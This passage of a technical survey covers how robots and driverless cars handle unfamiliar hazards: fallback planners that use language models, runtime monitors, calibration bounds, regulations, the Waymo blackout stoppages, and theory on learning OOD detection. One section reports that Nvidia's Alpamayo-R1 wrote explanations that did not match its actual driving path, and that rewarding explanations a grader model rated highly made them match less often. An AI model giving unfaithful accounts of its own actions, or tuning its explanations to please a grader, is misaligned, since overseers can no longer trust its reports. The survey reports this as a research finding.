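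The same idea would help a car. If it keeps going at 15 m/s for one second and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 34 metres to stop. If it instead brakes gently at 3 m/s² during that second, it needs 26 metres. But the car would also slow for every false alarm.

In 500 simulated drone flights, the planner always reached the fallback that the model chose. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a fallback path only after the danger was confirmed succeeded in 15%. The simulation allowed the model 1.5 seconds to answer, less than half of what GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged on the real drone's computer. The researchers prove that the robot will reach the chosen fallback if the answer arrives within the allowed time, but not that the choice will be right.

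On text descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, called for one in 52% of dangerous anomalies and 46% of harmless ones, which is close to guessing. In the test with a real drone, a keyboard that the drone had never encountered set off the alarm, and GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly let the drone land. When another drone occupied the landing spot, the system diverted to a second spot.

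### Preparing fallbacks before the alarm: FORTRESS

The fallbacks in that system were fixed places, and nothing kept the drone from flying through a fire to reach one. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a system called FORTRESS, which does the slow reasoning during normal operation and stores the results.

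Engineers first write fallback strategies in general terms, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car. The system periodically sends the current camera image to Molmo, a vision-language model that can point at things, with a prompt to mark places that match these descriptions. It then uses depth measurements to convert the marked pixels into positions in space, which it stores as possible goals.

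A language model also lists what could go wrong in the area, with entries such as "Near Human", "High Temperature" and "Worker Injury". The system measures how far a description e is from each of these failure modes f:

d = 1 − cos(e, f)

It then sets a threshold Δ for each failure mode so that nearly all descriptions known to be safe are at least Δ away from it. Any description closer than Δ counts as unsafe. Suppose the threshold for "Worker Injury" is 0.40. A ladder at a distance of 0.45 is safe, and so is a person at 0.43, but "a person on a ladder" at 0.32 is unsafe. A four-legged ANYmal robot made the same distinction in a room under construction, although its examples of safe scenes included no such accident.

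When a runtime monitor raises the alarm, the planner grows a tree of random short moves from the robot's position towards a stored goal. It rejects any move that would bring the robot too close to a solid obstacle or an unsafe object. If it finds no safe path, it tries another goal or strategy. Ganai and colleagues timed each step on a drone's onboard computer.

| Step | When | Average time | Distance at 15 m/s |
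|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo marks possible goals | In advance | 5.82 s | 87 m |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists failure modes | In advance | 15.65 s | 235 m |
| Check a description for danger | After the alarm | 0.011 s | 0.2 m |
| Plan a path | After the alarm | 1.28 s | 19 m |

To prepare goals in advance for a car, the system would have to search well ahead, because a car at 15 m/s may pass a gap on the hard shoulder before Molmo has marked it. A drone hovering above a few roofs doesn't have this problem.

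The researchers tested the safety check on descriptions of safe and unsafe scenes for a boat, a car and the ANYmal robot. The boat and car descriptions were synthetic, while the robot's came from real deployments. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe scenes caught and the share of safe scenes passed, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Boat | Car | ANYmal |
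|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS, OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| FORTRESS, Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 76% | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 76% | 61% | 64% |

Ganai and colleagues conclude that FORTRESS is more accurate than asking a reasoning model on the spot. This holds if one picks the best embedding model for each robot after seeing the results. A developer who had chosen Voyage AI for all three robots would have averaged 86%, against 84% for o3-mini. The speed advantage is much clearer, since o3-mini took 3.2 seconds per answer. Accuracy also depended on having about ten specific failure modes. When the researchers replaced them with the single word "Safe", no embedding model in the comparison scored above 63%.

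They then tested the planning in CARLA, with a simulated drone that had to land on a roof while avoiding people, fire engines and traffic cones. FORTRESS succeeded more than 90% of the time. One baseline, adapted from the fast-and-slow design, avoided only physical collisions, so it planned landings beside a fire engine or in the middle of a rooftop party. The other, adapted from Safe-Lang, stayed 4 metres away from every detected object, so it often found no path. The researchers gave both baselines the same goals from Molmo and the same planner, so the comparison is a fair test of the safety check.

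A real drone also had to choose among several model buildings. One was on fire, one had a ladder and caution tape on its roof, and one had parked vehicles. The drone landed on a roof garden. An external camera system tracked its position. All the landing tests used a single strategy, and they began after the alarm, so they do not show whether a monitor would have noticed the danger. Ganai and colleagues add that their fixed safety distances and stationary goals do not yet cover manoeuvres such as merging into moving traffic.

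### Driving models that reason before acting

In these systems, the general-purpose model advises a separate planner. Since 2024, developers have also built vision-language models that plan the path themselves. Examples include Waymo's research model EMMA, which writes the path as text, and Poutine, from Waymo's test of rare events.

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that first writes a short reason for its next move, such as steering right to avoid construction barriers. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path by starting from random values for acceleration and steering and correcting them in ten steps. This is faster than writing 128 numbers one after another. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 700,000 video segments labelled with reasons and compared it with a version trained to output only the path.

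| Test | Path only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, ordinary driving | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Path error, challenging cases | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulated scenes in which the car left the road | 17% | 11% |
| Simulated scenes with a close encounter | 4% | 3% |

Reasoning helped most in the challenging cases, as supporters of this view would expect. But the path error counts only the best of six predicted paths, which can't be identified while driving. The simulation had 75 scenes, so the difference in close encounters amounts to about one scene. The researchers chose those scenes for dense traffic, so the simulation is weak evidence about fallen cargo or floods.

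The written reasons could also be wrong. Before a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model drove up to construction barriers and wrote that it was following a red car and not reacting to any obstacle. The researchers then rewarded explanations that another AI model graded highly. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of explanations that matched the planned path fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for matching raised that share to 85%. When the researchers also added a reward for safety, the share was 83%, so about one in six explanations still did not match the path or could not be checked against it.

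Such mismatches are possible because the path does not depend on the explanation alone. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert draws on everything the larger model has computed, including its representation of the images. The car may therefore drive safely even when the explanation is wrong, but the explanation, like other readable outputs of end-to-end networks, is limited evidence of why the car moved as it did.

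Alpamayo-R1 took only 99 milliseconds per decision in road tests, during which a car moving at 15 m/s travels about 1.5 metres. According to Nvidia's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), its much larger successor has 34 billion parameters and needs more than 70 GB of memory on a data-centre processor. Nvidia intends developers to run it in the cloud and use it to train smaller models for the car. The larger size brought little improvement in planning. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026) gives a path error of 0.911 metres on challenging cases, compared with 0.916 metres for a predecessor less than a third as large.

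The same document has a result that favours general-purpose models. On Nvidia's test of reasoning about out-of-distribution scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is not a specialised driving model, scored 0.502. Nvidia's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) lists roadworks and emergency scenes among the test's situations. However, the test measures written reasoning, and a model that explains a blocked lane well may still be unable to drive round it.

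### The general-purpose model's own training distribution

General-purpose models have training distributions too. Sinha and colleagues also tried their fast alarm on simulated driving scenes, using vectors that CLIP computed directly from images. The alarm caught 86% of anomalies with 5% false alarms when the stored experience included the test routes. When the stored experience included only routes on which no anomaly ever appeared, false alarms rose to 57%. CLIP's vectors also reflect what a street looks like, so a new street was enough to set off the alarm.

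Working from text avoids this, since "parked car" is the same phrase in every street. A larger embedding model, Mistral, caught 95% of anomalies from text with 5% false alarms. But the researchers gave it correct object lists, and a real car would depend on a detector. OWL-ViT had learned from real photographs, so the simulator's graphics may explain many of its mistakes, and it could do better on real roads. Images taken at night or in heavy spray would still differ from clear photographs.

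Some successes may also depend less on reasoning than they seem to. The Tesla incidents were online before Elhafsi and colleagues recreated them, so the language model's training data may have included descriptions of traffic lights on trucks. Recall alone probably doesn't explain every success, given their other test scenes and the person on the ladder. A stronger test would use arrangements that nobody had described before the model's training ended.

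An indoor robot at a shut door can tolerate most of these weaknesses because it can stop, wait several seconds for an answer and ask again from another angle. A car has less time, and in the fast-and-slow design a wrong answer can cancel a correct alarm. One safeguard is to let the model add caution but not dismiss a solid object that lidar has measured in the lane. The car would then stop for the bundle of pipes even if the detector left it off the list. But it would also brake for a drifting plastic bag, a mistake the model's common sense was supposed to prevent.

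## Fifth view: expect perception to fail and design the system around it

Lidar can miss a pane of glass, an OOD score can be low for a grey plank on grey concrete, and a language model can receive a wrong list of objects. Supporters of the fifth view expect such failures to continue however good perception becomes, because nobody can test a detector on hazards nobody has thought of. They want the rest of the system to keep people safe when perception is wrong.

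In their 2022 system-level paper, Sinha and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar input matters through its effect on what the robot does. Suppose a delivery drone fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed and a nearby tree. Only the missed tree is likely to cause a collision. A monitor that scores the image alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because it has no information about the drone's path.

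The system can take the path into account by planning twice, once treating the suspect region as solid and once treating it as free. If both plans are the same, it can ignore the region for now. For example, it could ignore a mattress behind the crash barrier but not one in the lane.

Sinha and colleagues divide the problem into three timescales. The shortest is the fraction of a second in which the robot makes one decision. A moving robot always has to do something, unlike an image classifier, which can decline to answer, so a warning is useful only if the planner has a safe response to it.

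The second timescale is a single trip. Developers train on shuffled images from many trips, but a car usually drives in one kind of weather per trip, so its errors tend to cluster. If a detector misses an object in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, it will miss the object in five given frames about once in 100,000 tries. If all the misses come from heavy rain on a tenth of trips, it will miss the object five times in a row on every one of those trips. The robot can also make its inputs more familiar through its own choices, for example by flying slowly where it has little data.

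The third timescale is the months in which developers collect data and retrain, as in the fleet loop of the third view. Small robots make this harder. A delivery drone can store little data, and saving only crash recordings would not be enough, because crashes are very rare even when individual components often make mistakes.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor compares the output of perception with something that should agree with it, most obviously another sensor. If the camera network labels a patch "road" and lidar measures points 40 cm above the road surface there, at least one of them is wrong. The monitor can raise an alarm without identifying which.

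*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) extends this to whole perception systems. Its design runs several different AI models at once, checks their outputs, and combines those that pass. If the AI models fail, a switch passes control to a simpler perception path that uses no AI. The vehicle can then continue with reduced abilities instead of braking hard at the first disagreement.

Such redundancy helps much less if the parts fail together. Two detectors that each miss 10% of obstacles would both miss 1% if their errors were independent. If half of each detector's misses come from the same heavy spray, both miss at least 5%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a shared failure in sensing or timing can disable both the safeguard and the fallback behind it. It recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually.

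A monitor can also check whether the detector's output is consistent over time. A car travelling at 30 m/s with a camera recording ten frames a second gets 3 metres closer to a stationary object between frames. If the detector reports an object 60 metres ahead, then 57, then nothing, then 51, it probably missed the object in the third frame. But if it labels a fallen load "road" in every frame, the check won't catch the error, because the output is consistent.

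Developers can also train a second network to predict when the perception network will be wrong. They can get some of the training labels from the car's own recordings, since an object that was ambiguous at 80 metres is often clear at 20. A related method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs images unlike its training images poorly, so the reconstruction error works as an OOD score. Both the second network and the autoencoder have training distributions too, so they can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Sinha and colleagues describe many early monitors as heuristic, or impossible to verify once conditions change.

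### Setting the threshold

Whatever score the monitor computes, an engineer has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Conformal calibration is a way to do this by ranking past scores. Suppose the engineer has scores from 99 familiar inputs and wants false alarms on at most 5% of familiar inputs. The threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95

counting from the smallest, where n is the number of scores, α is the limit on false alarms, and the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm for any score above the 95th smallest.

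If the next familiar score comes from the same source as the other 99 and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are all ranked together. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. This is an average over all the sets of 99 that the engineer might have collected. For any one set, the long-run false alarm rate is typically between about 3% and 7%.

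This argument holds even if the score is useless. A monitor that produced random numbers would also meet the 5% limit, but it would catch only 5% of unfamiliar objects. The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar inputs but not how many unfamiliar objects the monitor misses. For example, if the threshold is 0.70 and a mattress scores 0.62, the monitor doesn't flag it.

Successive camera frames are so alike that they also break the assumption behind the ranking. A 5% false-alarm rate over many trips could mean no false alarms on 19 of every 20 trips and a continuous alarm on the other one.

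Limiting missed failures requires examples of failures. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, record trial runs in the new conditions and note when the perception error first exceeds a chosen limit. They call this a perception fault. They then calibrate on the OOD scores at those first faults. A run needs only one alarm, at or before its first fault, because the robot then switches to its fallback. Separate runs can be independent of one another even though the frames within a run are not. The resulting bound is

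chance of missing a fault ≤ δ + 1 / (N + 1) + TV

N is the number of recorded faults, and δ is a setting the engineer chooses. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the faults that occur in use differ from the recorded ones, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With 99 recorded faults and δ = 0.04, the bound is 5% if conditions stay the same. If a new kind of fog raises TV to 0.3, the bound rises to 35%.

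The method therefore suits expected changes, such as taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe and running some trials there first. Without further assumptions, nobody can calculate a tight value of TV for conditions that have not yet occurred. The developer also needs at least 20 faults for a 5% limit, because with fewer the monitor would always raise the alarm.

### Fallback-safe control, step by step

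An alarm doesn't help a drone over a busy road with nowhere to land. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone address this by changing how the robot moves before anything goes wrong. They start from model predictive control (MPC), in which a planner computes the best controls for the next few seconds, applies only the first, then plans again from the new position.

The engineers first decide how large a perception error the system must tolerate in normal operation. A high limit makes the robot cautious all the time, because it must leave room for the error, while a low limit triggers the fallback more often.

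They also define a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can remain safe without the suspect perception system. For example, a drone that has landed in a field no longer needs to detect obstacles in the air, and a stopped aircraft can hold its brakes without a camera. The fallback may use only measurements that the engineers assume will stay accurate, such as speed from wheel sensors.

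At every step, the planner then computes two plans. The normal plan pursues the task using all the sensors. The fallback plan has to reach the recovery set using only the remaining measurements. If R_k is the set of places and speeds the robot could have after k steps of the fallback, given the tolerated errors and disturbances such as wind, the main conditions are

R_k ⊆ X for k = 0, 1, …, T

R_(T+1) ⊆ X_R

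first control of the normal plan = first control of the fallback plan

X is the set of safe states, and X_R is the recovery set. The first condition keeps the robot safe on the way to the recovery set, and the second ensures that it arrives within T + 1 steps. The third, which the drone planner in the fourth view also uses, keeps the fallback available after the next move. If the monitor raises an alarm at the following step, the robot carries out the rest of the stored fallback plan and then stays in the recovery set. Otherwise, the planner computes both plans again.

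The researchers prove that the robot never leaves the safe states if it starts with a valid fallback and the monitor does not miss a fault. Adding the conformal bound gives a probability of safety for the whole system.

They first tested the planner on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor. The drone's position estimate was normally accurate to within a box 10 cm wide, but became random after the vision system failed. When vision failed during a landing, the new planner flew the drone up and away, while one that assumed perception would keep working crashed it. In a second test, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It kept the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only after the planner had found a fallback path to the far side. With a planner that looked for a fallback only after the failure, the drone came down on the road.

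The more realistic test used X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with detailed graphics. An aircraft had to taxi within 6 metres of a runway's centre line while a network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The researchers had trained the network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, then ran it at other times of day and in rain and snow. A perception error counted as a fault if it exceeded 1.3 metres or 7 degrees, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

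The monitor was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 more. The share of missed faults stayed within the limit at every setting. With a 5% limit, the aircraft almost never stopped in a run without a fault. With a 10% limit, it never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

These are strong results for 100 calibration runs, but the test runs had the same mix of weather, so the results don't show how the monitor would handle a hazard missing from both sets. All the experiments were simulations. The planner also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm, which would be a serious limitation for a driverless taxi. An aircraft on an empty runway can stop almost anywhere, unlike a car on a motorway.

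Later systems, including FORTRESS by Ganai and colleagues, use language models to propose fallbacks. Other work tries to keep the robot going by correcting the perception output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) learns from data the set of true states that could lie behind each output of a perception network, and uses this set to correct the output. In 54 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, the controllers always drove safely when they received the true state, but in only 9 when they received the network's output. With the correction, they drove safely in those 9 and in 33 of the other 45. In the remaining 12, the true state at some point lay outside the learned set, so the proof of safety no longer applied.

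*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of planners that keep a backup ready, still lists guarantees under uncertain perception among the field's central difficulties. It identifies adapting the set of recoverable states to current conditions as one promising direction. On a wet road, for example, a car would have fewer places from which it could still stop in time.

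### Operating limits, safe stops and human help

Some protection comes from how an operator runs the system. An ODD cannot exclude fallen cargo, but it can limit speed. The car that needed 90 metres to stop from 108 km/h would need about 23 metres from 50 km/h. At the lower speed, the car may still stop in time even if the detector finds the load late.

When a trip cannot safely continue, the usual aim is a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash. The hard shoulder is normally better than a live lane, and a car park is better than either, but a car with failing perception may not be able to reach the shoulder or a car park. *Physical AI* gives a household example of the same problem, in which a robot carrying a mug can make itself safer by putting the mug down, but only if it can reach a suitable surface.

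Remote assistance lets a person supply judgment that the software lacks. The person looks at the camera images and answers a question, such as whether the lane beyond the traffic cones is open, while the car drives itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over the network, so a delay or lost connection is more dangerous. Assistance works best when the car has already stopped, because people take time to answer.

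An indoor robot can ask people nearby for help. Carnegie Mellon's CoBots, office robots without arms, asked people to press lift buttons for them, and a robot at a shut door can ask a passer-by to open it. Whether it should wait for help or take another route depends on how often people pass, which varies with the time. If the detour takes two minutes and a willing person passes every minute on average, the robot should wait. At the weekend, when one passes every ten minutes, it should take the detour. The robot can learn these rates the same way it learns how often the door is shut. Waiting also does little harm unless the robot is blocking a fire exit.

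### What standards and rules require

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though no component has broken, for example because a working camera network labels cargo as road. It divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers test whether the system handles the known hazardous situations safely. They must also look for unknown ones, for example through long road trials and randomised simulation, and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Once the vehicles are in use, they must keep watching for new hazards.

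UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Developers must then measure whether the claims hold in service. If the safety case is based on one unrecognised obstacle per 10,000 km and the fleet meets three, the developers must revise the argument or the system. Neither standard requires a particular OOD detector or sets a minimum score for one, and both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

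Regulators have moved in the same direction. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June. The rules require vehicles to pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and they require manufacturers to monitor vehicles after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the draft emphasised a safety case instead of a single performance figure. This suits unknown hazards, since nobody can write a pass-or-fail test for them in advance, but much then depends on how rigorously the assessor questions the manufacturer's argument.

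The rules come in two forms. One is a global technical regulation, which countries put into effect through their own laws. The other is UN Regulation 185, which covers vehicle approval and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving participating countries six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do, and it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

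The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022; current consolidated version March 2026) already sets binding rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It requires a vehicle to recognise the limits of its ODD and bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it cannot continue. The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a safety defect. A paper that NHTSA submitted to the UN working group in October lists safety cases and remote assistance only as potential chapters, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

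The UN texts have gaps on the fallbacks that this approach relies on. Another working paper on GlobalAutoRegs lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first version left out. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, points out that manufacturers do not have to report a fallback stop that ends in an unsafe place. The rules also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, but a car that stops safely by its own criteria can still disrupt traffic considerably.

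### When stopping is the hazard

Critics of this view object that a stopped vehicle is itself an obstacle. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some waited in the road.

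*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, reports that 829 Waymo vehicles in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes between noon and 11 p.m. The car eventually drove on in 96% of cases, which leaves up to 64 in which someone had to retrieve it by hand. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters had to move another at the substation fire before more crews could get in.

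Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It concedes that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the robotaxis and the power cut, but it believes that busy staff left many incidents unreported.

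Stopping to request help is a sensible rule for one car that can't interpret a scene, but it can fail for a fleet. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote assistants, and each request takes a minute to answer. If each car requests help once every five hours, the assistants receive fewer than three requests a minute and the cars hardly wait. If a blackout makes every car request help after every 15 minutes of driving, the assistants can still answer only ten requests a minute, so they need 80 minutes to get through the whole fleet. Each car then waits about 64 minutes for every 15 it drives.

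The cars may also block one another. According to an analysis on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were stuck behind others, so assistants may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. The remote link can also fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stranded in the streets.

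Supporters of the fifth view can reply that the blackout is a reason to design the whole system more carefully. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". On this account, the fallback should have included enough assistants, a way to work without them, and a plan for clearing the streets.

Waymo has since begun sending cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added as a precaution. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March and described better training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first. The company would not disclose how many remote operators it has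 for each car, so outsiders cannot tell whether it could handle a larger emergency.

California's new rules for autonomous vehicles, adopted in April 2026, deal with part of the problem. ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and that local officials can close areas to the cars during an emergency. Companies must also train remote staff and report immobilised vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

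The difficulty persists. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power and needed towing. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company suspended service in the city in November after several cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams. Stopping short of floodwater is the right decision for the first car to reach it, but the cars behind need a different fallback, such as rerouting based on the first car's report before they enter the street.

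## Can a system learn what is unfamiliar from familiar data alone?

An OOD score from a network trained only on ordinary street scenes has to separate those scenes from objects the network has never processed. Supporters of the second view think this works often enough to be useful, while those of the other four try to depend on it less. Part of the disagreement is mathematical, because researchers can prove what a system can and cannot learn from familiar data alone.

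### An example with ten intervals

In the standard formulation, a learner receives samples from a familiar distribution, D_in, and must produce a rule that accepts or rejects any new input. The new inputs come from a mixture:

D = (1 − π) D_in + π D_out

D_out is the unfamiliar distribution, from which the learner has no samples, and π is the share of inputs that come from it. The rule makes an error when it rejects a familiar input or accepts an unfamiliar one.

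Suppose each input is a number and familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of all new inputs are unfamiliar, and these all fall in the same one of ten equal intervals, such as 0.3 to 0.4. A learner that knows the interval can reject everything in it. This catches every unfamiliar input and wrongly rejects a tenth of the familiar ones, so the learner misclassifies 5% of all new inputs.

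Now suppose the learner does not know which interval it is. A rule that rejects a share r of the line wrongly rejects a share r of the familiar inputs. Averaged over the ten possibilities, it misses a share 1 − r of the unfamiliar ones. The average error is

½ r + ½ (1 − r) = ½

This is 50% for every r, no better than chance. More samples of familiar data would not help, because the learner already knows the familiar distribution exactly.

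Even a rough idea of where unfamiliar inputs fall would help. If they have a 55% chance of being in the last interval and a 5% chance of being in each of the others, rejecting the last interval cuts the average error to 27.5%. But the learner cannot get those percentages from familiar samples. In practice, outlier exposure gets this information from stand-in obstacles, and a height test gets it from physics.

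### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 conference paper on when a detection rule can be learned. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar samples, gets as close as desired to the lowest error its family of rules allows. The same algorithm must do so for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. Ordinary classification is learnable in this sense for any distribution, as long as the family of rules is not too flexible. But if any pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is possible, no algorithm can learn detection, except in the trivial case where all the rules divide the inputs in the same way.

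One cause is overlap, when the same input can come from either distribution. A distant grey plank and a strip of repaired concrete might produce identical pixels. In the ten-interval example, rejecting the interval reduces the error only if unfamiliar inputs make up more than one input in eleven. Even a learner that knows the interval must therefore also know how common unfamiliar inputs are, which it cannot learn from familiar samples either.

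Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable for families of rules with a finite VC dimension, which means there is a largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension. Without overlap, suitable networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, though the number is very large. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7,398 different pictures.

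If the familiar distribution is one of a finite list, detection is learnable exactly when a condition called compatibility holds. Compatibility requires a single rule to be close to the best possible on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. The ten-interval example fails this condition because a rule that accepts all familiar inputs also accepts all ten intervals. Detection is also learnable, with a suitable family of rules, when a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs and all inputs lie in a bounded region. Fang and colleagues leave open the case where unfamiliar inputs closely resemble familiar ones, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

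Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability from uniform, where the number of samples needed for a given accuracy is known in advance, to non-uniform, where that number can depend on the unknown distribution and the learner may keep collecting samples until it has enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri find that even non-uniform learning can fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose one number out of a million is unfamiliar and the rest are familiar and equally likely. After 1,000 samples, the learner has seen about 0.1% of the familiar numbers. If it accepts the numbers it hasn't seen, it always misses the unfamiliar one, and if it rejects them, it rejects about 99.9% of familiar inputs. More samples would eventually solve this, but they prove that no procedure is guaranteed to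 succeed when inputs can be any point on a line. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. With further assumptions, however, many of the negative results become positive.

| What the learner can assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | If familiar inputs lie in a region of limited, known size |
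| No overlap, and one distribution has a density that changes smoothly | Yes | If familiar inputs lie in a region of limited, known size |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

When there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the algorithm accepts anything within a distance τ of a familiar sample. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as samples accumulate. But it may need an enormous number of samples. If τ is 0.1, five well-placed samples cover all the numbers from 0 to 1. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 3.9 billion, and network features often have hundreds of dimensions. The guarantee is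 therefore useful in practice only if familiar inputs occupy a small part of the feature space.

### Do the usual scores answer the right question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examine what real networks learn. They argue that neither distance in feature space nor uncertainty about the label shows whether an input comes from another distribution, and that no adjustment to the scoring formulas can fix this.

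A network trained on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks recognised those classes with 95% accuracy. When it was given pictures of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks by features that dogs share, such as fur, and nothing in its training requires it to learn what separates cats from dogs. Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is guessing. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

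Li and colleagues then measured how much of the error comes from the features themselves. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained a linear classifier, or "oracle", on the network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never has the unfamiliar images to train on. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They call its remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a non-linear classifier might extract more from the same features.

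They also found that Mahalanobis distance did not use all the useful information in the features. When they restricted it to the directions in feature space that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting close-up textures, plants and animals. Choosing the right directions requires knowing what the unfamiliar images are like, so the ten-interval problem also arises in real networks.

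Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, independently measured a similar gap in 19 tests on seven datasets. A classifier trained with examples of the unfamiliar class reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors fitted only to familiar data did not close the gap. The size of the gap varied greatly. For office memos, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937, not far below the trained classifier's 0.985. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, little better than chance, while the classifier scored 0.882. A developer without unfamiliar examples could not have known which result to expect.

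Scores based on uncertainty can also flag familiar images and miss unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the network is unsure which label to choose even though the image is familiar. Li and colleagues obtained an AUROC of only about 0.6 when they compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD. Networks labelled unfamiliar striped textures so confidently that detection was close to guessing. With maximum softmax as the score, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images.

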